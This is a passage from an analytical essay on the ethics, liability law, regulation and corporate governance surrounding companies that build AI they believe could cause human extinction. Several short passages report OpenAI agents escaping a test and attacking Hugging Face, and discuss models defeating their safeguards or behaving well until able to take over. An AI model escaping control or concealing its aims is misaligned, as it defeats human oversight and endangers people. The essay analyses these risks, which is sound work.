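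Rendall and colleagues also answer the best argument for racing, which Aschenbrenner made in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" and then use part of it to work on safety. The race model partly supports him, since its leading team is more careful when it is further ahead. But his plan works only if China does not attack before the lead becomes decisive, and if the American government then chooses to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would, and they warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States.

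They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. In their view, China's public statements and conduct do not suggest that it is, and much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies that benefit from it. They warn that this talk could start a race by persuading China that it has to compete.

This is a fairly strong case against racing as a national policy, but it only partly answers Amodei. Even if China is not racing now, it could overtake a company that stopped. American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei's November essay as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But we can't infer from this lead how fast China would advance on its own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation,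 in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. If rivals learn a lot from the leaders this way, the leaders are speeding up the competitors they fear, and stopping would slow those competitors down.

In November 2026 Hinton told Channel 4 News that it was good that Anthropic warned of the dangers, but he was not convinced either that it should carry on because China might otherwise get there first. He asked whether someone who was worried should join the more careful company in the hope that it would win, or "just try and slow everything down anyway", and he favours slowing down. Hinton's expertise in neural networks makes him a good judge of the technology, but it gives him no special insight into what China would do.

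### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Suppose a company's refusal would change nothing, because a rival would do the same work just as well and just as soon. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He observed that most of us are reluctant to take it seriously, but that it is very hard to rebut if we judge decisions only by their consequences.

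For example, a scientist might take a job in a chemical weapons laboratory, knowing that someone else would accept it if he refused. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College lecture notes on Glover's essay, Glover accepts that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference. But he thinks people often overlook the difference their acts make.

Glover imagines a hundred villagers who each have a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet together the bandits take all the food. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one villager's lunch.

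An AI researcher's contribution to a race may look just as small. Suppose that a thousand researchers together speed up the race enough to add 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Each researcher's share is 0.002 points, or an average of 160,000 deaths in a world of 8 billion. A small share in a vast risk can therefore be serious, though this reasoning does not apply to a researcher who would immediately be replaced by someone equally good.

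An act can also have indirect effects. Pomona College describes what Glover calls spirals, in which one small change leads to others, as when a party loses support because people expect it to lose. A company that stops might make it easier for the next one to stop. If everyone accepts the excuse, each company will carry on because it expects the others to, even if most of them would prefer to end the race.

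Derek Parfit's work on joint harm challenges the excuse itself. He imagined two gunmen who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, the man would have been murdered and neither gunman would have done wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if no single act in the set makes a difference.

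Companies that are all building superintelligence resemble the gunmen, because each points to what the others are doing. The comparison is weaker for a person who takes a job at one of these companies, since the applicant who would otherwise have been hired has done nothing. But even a company that makes no difference alone can share responsibility for what the industry does, so being replaceable is at best a partial excuse.

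Anthropic claims to improve the outcome, which is a better defence. The Pomona notes also describe the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of Jim, in which a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim shoots one of them, in which case the captain will spare the other nineteen. If only consequences matter, Jim should shoot. Williams thought this ignored Jim's integrity, because a person is specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what others do.

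If the first row of the table above were accurate, an AI company would have an even better case than Jim, because its joining would lower everyone's risk from 20 percent to 18.4 percent. Nobody could reasonably complain that the company had joined instead of doing nothing, but people could still complain about the remaining 18.4 percent, which the companies impose together, and about any safer course that this company passed up. Unlike Jim, AI executives also sought their role and may become very rich from it, and they are guessing what their rivals will do, while Jim knows what the captain will do.

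### What the companies have done

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety commitment, took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

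This made the replaceability defence company policy. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. But if every company followed the same rule, none would pause while the race was close, which is when the race model predicts the least safety. The change is also evidence against the race to the top, because competition seems to have lowered the careful company's standards.

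The July letter in which AI employees asked the US government for help with pacing AI development is good evidence that many people inside the companies would welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone. Senior people at both OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, which also weakens the claim that rivals are all determined to go as fast as they can. But signing required little sacrifice and did not commit any of them to stop work if the government refused.

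Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

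His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting the training of new models.

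His essay also undermines part of his defence. He thinks that an extra year or two for alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a leading company does harm whenever it brings those capabilities closer, even if a rival would have reached them eventually. If a two-year delay would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10, each month of delay would cut it by about 0.4 percentage points, saving 33 million lives on average. To justify building at full speed, a company would have to show that its influence on others was worth more than that.

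Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Hassabis was also supportive, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

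The governments were less receptive to a slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected one and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's" development of AI. So an American executive can still say that nobody has made his main domestic competitors slow down, though he can no longer say that they refuse to consider it.

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's report on the essay adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Anthropic also bars each new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later ones for its first 14 days, except in safety work. Google had released four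 Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

These steps count in Anthropic's favour because it took them alone and, according to Amodei, without an incident forcing it to. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. But he chose the length himself, and six weeks is far short of the year or two that he thinks could make a large difference. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) argued that his proposals would not prevent the most dangerous advances.

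### Would they stop if everyone else did?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union as a possible prisoner's dilemma. Each country would most like to be the only one to develop new weapons. Its second choice is that neither does, its third is that both do, and its last is that only the other does. Each therefore does better by building, whatever the other decides, so both build and get their third choice instead of their second.

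A builder who fears extinction should prefer that nobody races to superintelligence, even if he would win, because winning gives him little if his own AI then kills him. He has a reason to build only if he expects others to, and an agreement he could trust would remove that reason. Someone who wants to win even if everyone else is willing to stop cannot use the other companies as an excuse, because they are not the reason he is building.

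It is easy to claim that one would stop if others did, so a builder who means it should announce his conditions for stopping, let outsiders check that he keeps his word, and support binding rules even when they cost his company money. He should also slow down where he can safely do so on his own. Parfit notes that when a situation recurs, one side's choice may influence what the other does later, so restraint that looks pointless today could make an agreement more likely.

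By this standard, Amodei has a better claim to the defence than a builder who only says that AI is inevitable. He has proposed conditions, invited evaluators in and accepted a delay. But he also has reasons to build that don't depend on his rivals. In the second essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that companies can build AI safely and that the benefits are great, so he apparently wants everyone to go on building at a slower pace. What others do can excuse him for going faster than he would like, but he still has to justify the risk that would remain at the pace he prefers, by showing that it is small or that the benefits are worth it.

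He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This is the right promise for someone who fears extinction, but it means he does not think the danger of an authoritarian victory is enough reason to build. The promise's value depends on what would change his mind, and he states it in the essay without specifying a test result or level of risk.

### Staying or leaving

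An employee can more plausibly claim to be replaceable than a company can. If a programmer leaves a rich AI company, the company will probably hire another. The departure then affects the race only through the delay in filling the job and any difference in skill between the two people, so its effect may be close to nothing. A few researchers with rare abilities are much harder to replace, so they have a weaker excuse for work that makes AI more dangerous.

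Leaving can also matter for reasons other than the lost labour. Anthropic replaced, or could have replaced, whatever work Jacob Coxon did in his four months there, but his resignation started a public argument that drew in his senior colleagues. If companies change their practices because a few candidates explain why they turned down a job, as in Amodei's story about recruits, they may also pay attention when employees explain why they are leaving. Most resignations don't attract that kind of attention, though, and people who leave quietly may change very little.

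The case for staying is strongest for people who work on safety. A company that loses its most worried researchers may replace them with less worried ones, and it will have fewer people able to recognise a dangerous model or willing to object to releasing it. If a safety researcher lowers the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point more than her replacement would, she saves 80,000 lives on average. But her work may also make the company's products easier to sell. If the extra money speeds up the race enough to raise the risk by twice as much, she does more harm than good by staying, and she is unlikely to know the size of either effect.

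Since she can't calculate the answer, she could ask how she would find out if she were wrong. A researcher who believes she is making AI safer should be able to point to a decision that she or her team changed, such as a delayed release or a fixed flaw. She can decide in advance what would make her leave, before her shares and friendships make new risks seem tolerable. She can also ask whether the company lets her warn outsiders. If it ignores her advice and keeps her from speaking publicly, her main contribution may be her reputation.

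Staying to make models more capable is harder to defend. An engineer who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this work ends in extinction can't say he is lowering the risk just because his employer also has a safety team. He may believe that his company is the safest one and needs to stay ahead, but that belief relies on his employer's whole argument about the race, including its estimates of things nobody has measured. If he stays only because someone else would take the job, the same excuse is true of almost everyone at the company, yet the company could not go on without them as a group.

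## What may governments, courts and investors do about builders who accept the risk?

Most of the law that keeps companies careful takes effect after an accident. If a factory poisons a river, the people downstream sue, a court orders the owner to pay, and the insurer raises its price. Owners who expect this take precautions. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue or pay, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a company from taking that risk.

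Lawsuits also only weakly deter companies from risking very large disasters that leave survivors. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Anthropic sold shares in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $138 for each of the world's 8 billion people.

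This cap distorts a firm's choices, as an invented example shows. A firm worth $100 billion can build a system that will earn it $20 billion if all goes well but has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The firm keeps all the profit and can lose at most its $100 billion, so its expected gain is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or $8 billion. It could also spend $8 billion on a safety measure that halves the risk.

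| Choice | Expected result for the firm | Expected result for everyone, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |
| Build | +$8 billion | −$982 billion |
| Build with the safety measure | +$6 billion | −$489 billion |

The firm goes ahead without the safety measure, because halving the risk is worth $501 billion to everyone together but only $6 billion to the firm. If the disaster is extinction, no court will be left to collect even the $100 billion, so a firm that cares only about money it can still spend will value the measure at $1 billion. Real executives don't want to die, and many care about other people, but the threat of damages adds nothing to those motives.

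Insurance usually fills part of this gap, because an insurer can pay more than the firm could and will insist on precautions before covering it. But according to CBS News, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI accident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover.

### Damages for a warning accident

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to charge companies for such risks in advance. When an accident small enough for a court to handle shows that the same failure could have been vastly worse, he would let the court add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's loss, to cover the uninsurable risk the company ran. He would also hold developers liable for some AI accidents without proof of carelessness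 and require them to carry insurance.

In a simplified version, let *p* be the chance that a system causes an uninsurable disaster, *H* the harm it would do, and *q* the chance that it causes a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. The punitive damages for the smaller accident should then be

*D* = *pH*/*q*

Suppose *p* is 1 in 100,000, *H* is $100 trillion and *q* is 1 in 10. The expected uninsured harm is $1 billion, so the company should pay $10 billion if the smaller accident happens. With a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, it faces an expected cost of $1 billion before any accident occurs. Halving *p* would halve that cost, so the company, unlike the capped firm, has a reason to spend money on safety.

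The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might qualify under Weil's idea, since OpenAI's agents did limited damage but had escaped from a test. A court applying the idea would ask what else agents with that flaw could have done.

Weil's proposal faces several obstacles in American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would award them even when the conduct was neither. In 2003 the Supreme Court held, in *State Farm v. Campbell*, that few awards more than nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional. If the smaller accident in the example did $20 million of damage, Weil's award would be 500 times the loss. The Court also ruled in 2007 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. But in 1993 it had upheld an award of 526 times the loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have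 done much more harm than it did. Legislatures could write the remedy into a statute, which would help, but they could not override the constitutional limits.

A jury would also have to estimate *p*, which nobody knows how to measure. Weil can fairly answer that the present system in effect sets the charge at zero, and that a rough estimate would be closer to the truth. The size of the damages is a more serious problem. If a human life is valued at only $1 million, extinction is a loss of $8,000 trillion. With *q* at 1 in 10, a company worth $1.1 trillion could pay in full only if its extinction risk were below about 1 in 73,000. Many builders put the risk thousands of times higher, so the damages would bankrupt the company long before they matched the danger. Fear of bankruptcy after a small accident would still deter a company more than a penalty that could be imposed only after extinction.

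Punitive damages also depend on a smaller accident happening before a catastrophe. If a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over, courts would have no earlier case to hear. A company facing ruinous damages might also try to hide an accident. Punitive damages could therefore make companies more careful about failures that show up early, but they are a poor defence against a sudden loss of control.

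### A warning as evidence

An executive's estimate of the danger would be an obvious exhibit in such a lawsuit. American rules of evidence generally let plaintiffs use a company's statements against it, including statements its employees made about matters within their jobs while they worked there. So Evan Hubinger's post about a risk above 10 percent might be admissible against Anthropic.

The post would help prove that the company knew of a danger, which is one part of recklessness, but it would not prove the rest. Hubinger was estimating the risk from AI as a whole over ten years, and a plaintiff would have to show that the company disregarded the risk of the particular failure that hurt her. The company could also argue that the risk was justified, and a judge might exclude talk of extinction altogether, as the judge did in Musk's lawsuit.

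Prosecutors would not always have to wait for someone to be hurt. The *Model Penal Code* includes a minor offence of recklessly endangering another person, which covers conduct that puts someone in danger of death. But a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular act of training or release created that danger, and experts disagree too widely for that. An executive's estimate of the chance of extinction is far from enough to convict anyone today.

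Even so, if candour made companies easier to sue, their lawyers would tell executives to stop giving estimates of the risk and researchers to stop writing them down. The public would then lose some of its best evidence about the danger. An executive who never asked how large the risk was could also end up safer in court than one who asked and told the truth.

American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was at fault, because owners would otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Legislators could protect honest safety reviews in a similar way while leaving companies liable for what they did about the findings. They could also require every large developer to report its risk estimates and reasoning to a regulator, so that companies no longer gained by staying silent. Courts should be able to use a company's public warning as proof that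 it knew of the risk, but they should give much more weight to what the company did afterward.

### Permission beforehand

If penalties come too late, a government can require developers to justify a system before they build or release it. One method is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

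A developer can argue that a weak AI model could not do serious harm even if it tried. For a stronger model, the developer may need evidence that safeguards would stop it. If the model could defeat the safeguards, the developer has to argue that it would not try, which is the hardest claim to support because nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its inner workings. Oil engineers know what makes gas explode, but developers making a safety case for superintelligence would start from much weaker science.

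Approval just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during testing, like the attack on Hugging Face, or damage that a model does while a company uses it internally to write code or design its successor. A useful rule would therefore require approval before a large training run begins, when the developer can only predict what the model will do, and again before internal use and before sale.

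Somebody other than the developer has to check the evidence. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Nat Purser, who works there, says that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the companies they audit pay them. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose products they rated, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that failed in 2008.

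A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. Pollution is much easier to measure than a model's intentions, but the result is good evidence that who hires the auditor affects what the auditor reports.

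Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would see more than an auditor who visits once a year. They could watch how a company under pressure to release a model reacts to a bad test result. But access alone does not let them stop anything, so their value depends on whether they can report to an authority that can.

### What the law requires now

No American or European law yet makes an AI company prove that a frontier model is safe before training it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to general supervision. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and can order a model off the market. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025),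 in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the Act "does not directly confront the fundamental risk of human extinction". That is slightly too harsh, because the Act's preamble lists loss of control among the risks developers should consider. But the Act sets no limit on how large that risk may be.

In the United States, the states have acted first, including California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Such rules help outsiders find out what a company is doing, but the company still decides whether to proceed. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation,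 an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's figures.

The most prominent federal arrangement is the accord that Altman, Amodei, Musk and three other technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026. AP reports that it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. A company that broke the accord would suffer embarrassment but no legal penalty.

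In June 2026 the government nevertheless forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It used export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. This is some evidence that suspending a commercial model is feasible, but export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law. Officials wrote them to keep technology from foreign rivals, and they set no safety standard for developers to meet.

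Congress may pass the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill covers developers who use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and would let the government halt dangerous deployments. The original version would have barred states from adding certain duties of their own. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that offer more protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not yet published the full text.

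The November elections improved such bills' chances but did not make them likely to pass. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need dozens of Republican votes to pass a bill that Trump vetoed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bills with support in both parties but calls their scope and timing uncertain. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

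### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October 2026, would give the government emergency power to block a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. This harm threshold resembles the one in California's SB 53. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such a risk within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

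Zeteo misread this as a proposal to let a model kill or badly hurt as many as 50 people at a time. The threshold doesn't make harm below it legal, just as a law that lets officials evacuate a valley when a dam is about to burst doesn't make it legal to drown one person. If an AI system killed 40 people, their families could still sue the developer and prosecutors could still bring charges, unless another clause took those rights away.

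Other clauses in the draft deserve more of the criticism. CNA reports that the draft would bar every other federal department and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could therefore lose ways to stop a model that threatened 40 people, even though killing them would remain unlawful.

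For extinction risk, the draft's requirement that a danger be "imminent" could matter more than its threshold of 50 deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-160-million chance of extinction amounts to 50 expected deaths, and Hubinger's estimate of the chance is about 16 million times higher. But a danger that may take years to develop is hardly imminent, so a judge might find that the law gives no power to stop a training run that experts thought would lead to disaster two models later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. To cover the risk that the builders themselves describe, a law would need a second test, based on how capable a system is and whether anyone can show that people control it.

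### The case for prohibition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. The bill they unveiled on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety staff.

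The penalties directly address the capped loss. Individuals could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Both penalties would apply to building the system, whether or not it had harmed anyone, so courts could enforce them before a catastrophe.

The bill's definition of superintelligence needs more work. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' announcement, which describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the bill's summary also includes systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that this covers products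 already on sale. Developers who could face prison are entitled to know in advance which systems are illegal.

A national ban would also leave other countries free to continue. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimate that an American pause alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their draft treaty therefore begins with the United States and China and tries to draw in everyone else. It limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

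| Operations used in training | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The treaty would prohibit training above one hundredth of the computing power at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to regulate. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

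Inspectors could check compliance because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments would locate the existing chips, track new ones and watch how their owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Members would use export controls and sanctions to pressure countries that stayed out, and could disrupt those countries' projects as a last resort.

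Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with three alternatives and rate the danger of each:

| Policy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
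| Rivals slow one another by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgements of two researchers whose institute campaigns for a halt, so they are more useful for explaining the argument than as evidence for it. The more widely useful part of the proposal is the "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier development if governments decide to. Someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake today can still want governments to be able to order one after a near-disaster.

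### Do states already have a duty to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even while experts disagree about how large that risk is. They regard the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, as a general principle of international law. It holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. They combine this principle with human rights treaties, which require states to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it.

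The right to life is the stronger half of the argument, because states already have to protect people from dangers that private companies create. The precautionary principle is more contested, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly how to define it. It also gives less guidance when both choices are dangerous, as they are if blocking AI would delay cures.

Enforcement is the larger weakness. China has signed the main treaty on civil and political rights, which protects the right to life, but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it on terms that prevent people from relying on it directly in American courts. Governments can use the argument as a respectable reason to negotiate, and critics can use it to judge those that do nothing. But nobody can use it to obtain an order that would stop a training run, and a duty to regulate leaves open whether a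 state should choose audits, licences or a ban.

### Objections to a ban

Scher and colleagues themselves list many of the drawbacks of a halt. It would delay or forgo the useful abilities of better AI, cause losses in industry and financial markets, and give up America's technological lead. Patients who died of diseases that a later system could have cured would lose the most. These losses are a stronger objection to a ban with no way to end it, such as the permanent one Sanders proposes, than to a treaty that would end when scientists could show that development was safe. MIRI's researchers admit, though, that this might take decades.

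Enforcement would also get harder with time, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same number of operations. If efficiency tripled each year, then in little more than four years a training run at the treaty's limit would match one that now takes 100 times as much computing. The draft treaty therefore restricts certain research as well as chips, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Policing what mathematicians and programmers think about is much more intrusive and much less likely to succeed than counting large data centres, which governments can do with some confidence.

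Governments could keep such powers after the need for them has passed. A state that knows where every large group of chips is, and may question researchers about their ideas, has tools a dictator would want. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but they expect it to create fewer than the present race does. They may be right, because one government with superintelligence would have a far more powerful tool than an inspectorate. Independent courts, published rules and an expiry date that legislators must vote to extend would reduce the danger in a democracy, but China, the other indispensable member, has no independent courts.

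Countries that refuse to join are a problem for any treaty. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years. Sanctions might deter a small country, but sabotaging a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war that the treaty is meant to prevent. These difficulties are strong reasons not to expect a complete ban soon, but much weaker reasons against registering chips, agreeing on how to inspect them and requiring approval for the largest training runs. Those measures would make a later halt possible and would be useful even without one.

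### Who can overrule Anthropic's management?

Until governments act, companies decide whether to accept the risk, so it matters who controls them. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general votes, which leaves public investors with 49.9 percent however many shares they buy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which describes the company's prospectus. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic says the trustees own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits.

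NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself. But the trust can replace most of the board, which could dismiss him. Thezvi reports that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and describes it as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

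Formal power over a chief executive may not be enough in a crisis. OpenAI's board, which had no legal duty to increase profits, fired Altman in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he was back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who owned valuable shares. Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure if they tried to stop a profitable model, since many of its staff also own shares.

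Investors knew about these terms when they bought. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company warned in its filing that it might make decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company also warned that the trust and the founders might have different interests from other shareholders. The structure protects the founders equally from investors who want them to move faster and from those who want them to slow down. Thezvi found that the company's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company warns it could lose to rivals if this fails, so the founders have told investors that they intend to keep going.

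Disclosure does little for people who own no shares. Only investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a stranger whom the product endangers gains no claim from it, and the company can file it without that stranger's agreement. Journalists and legislators can still use what the company had to reveal. The admission about insurance is a good argument for prior approval, since it shows that the usual system of compensation cannot cover the harm.

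Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects. But those people can't enforce that requirement. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, that threshold was about 24,000 shares.
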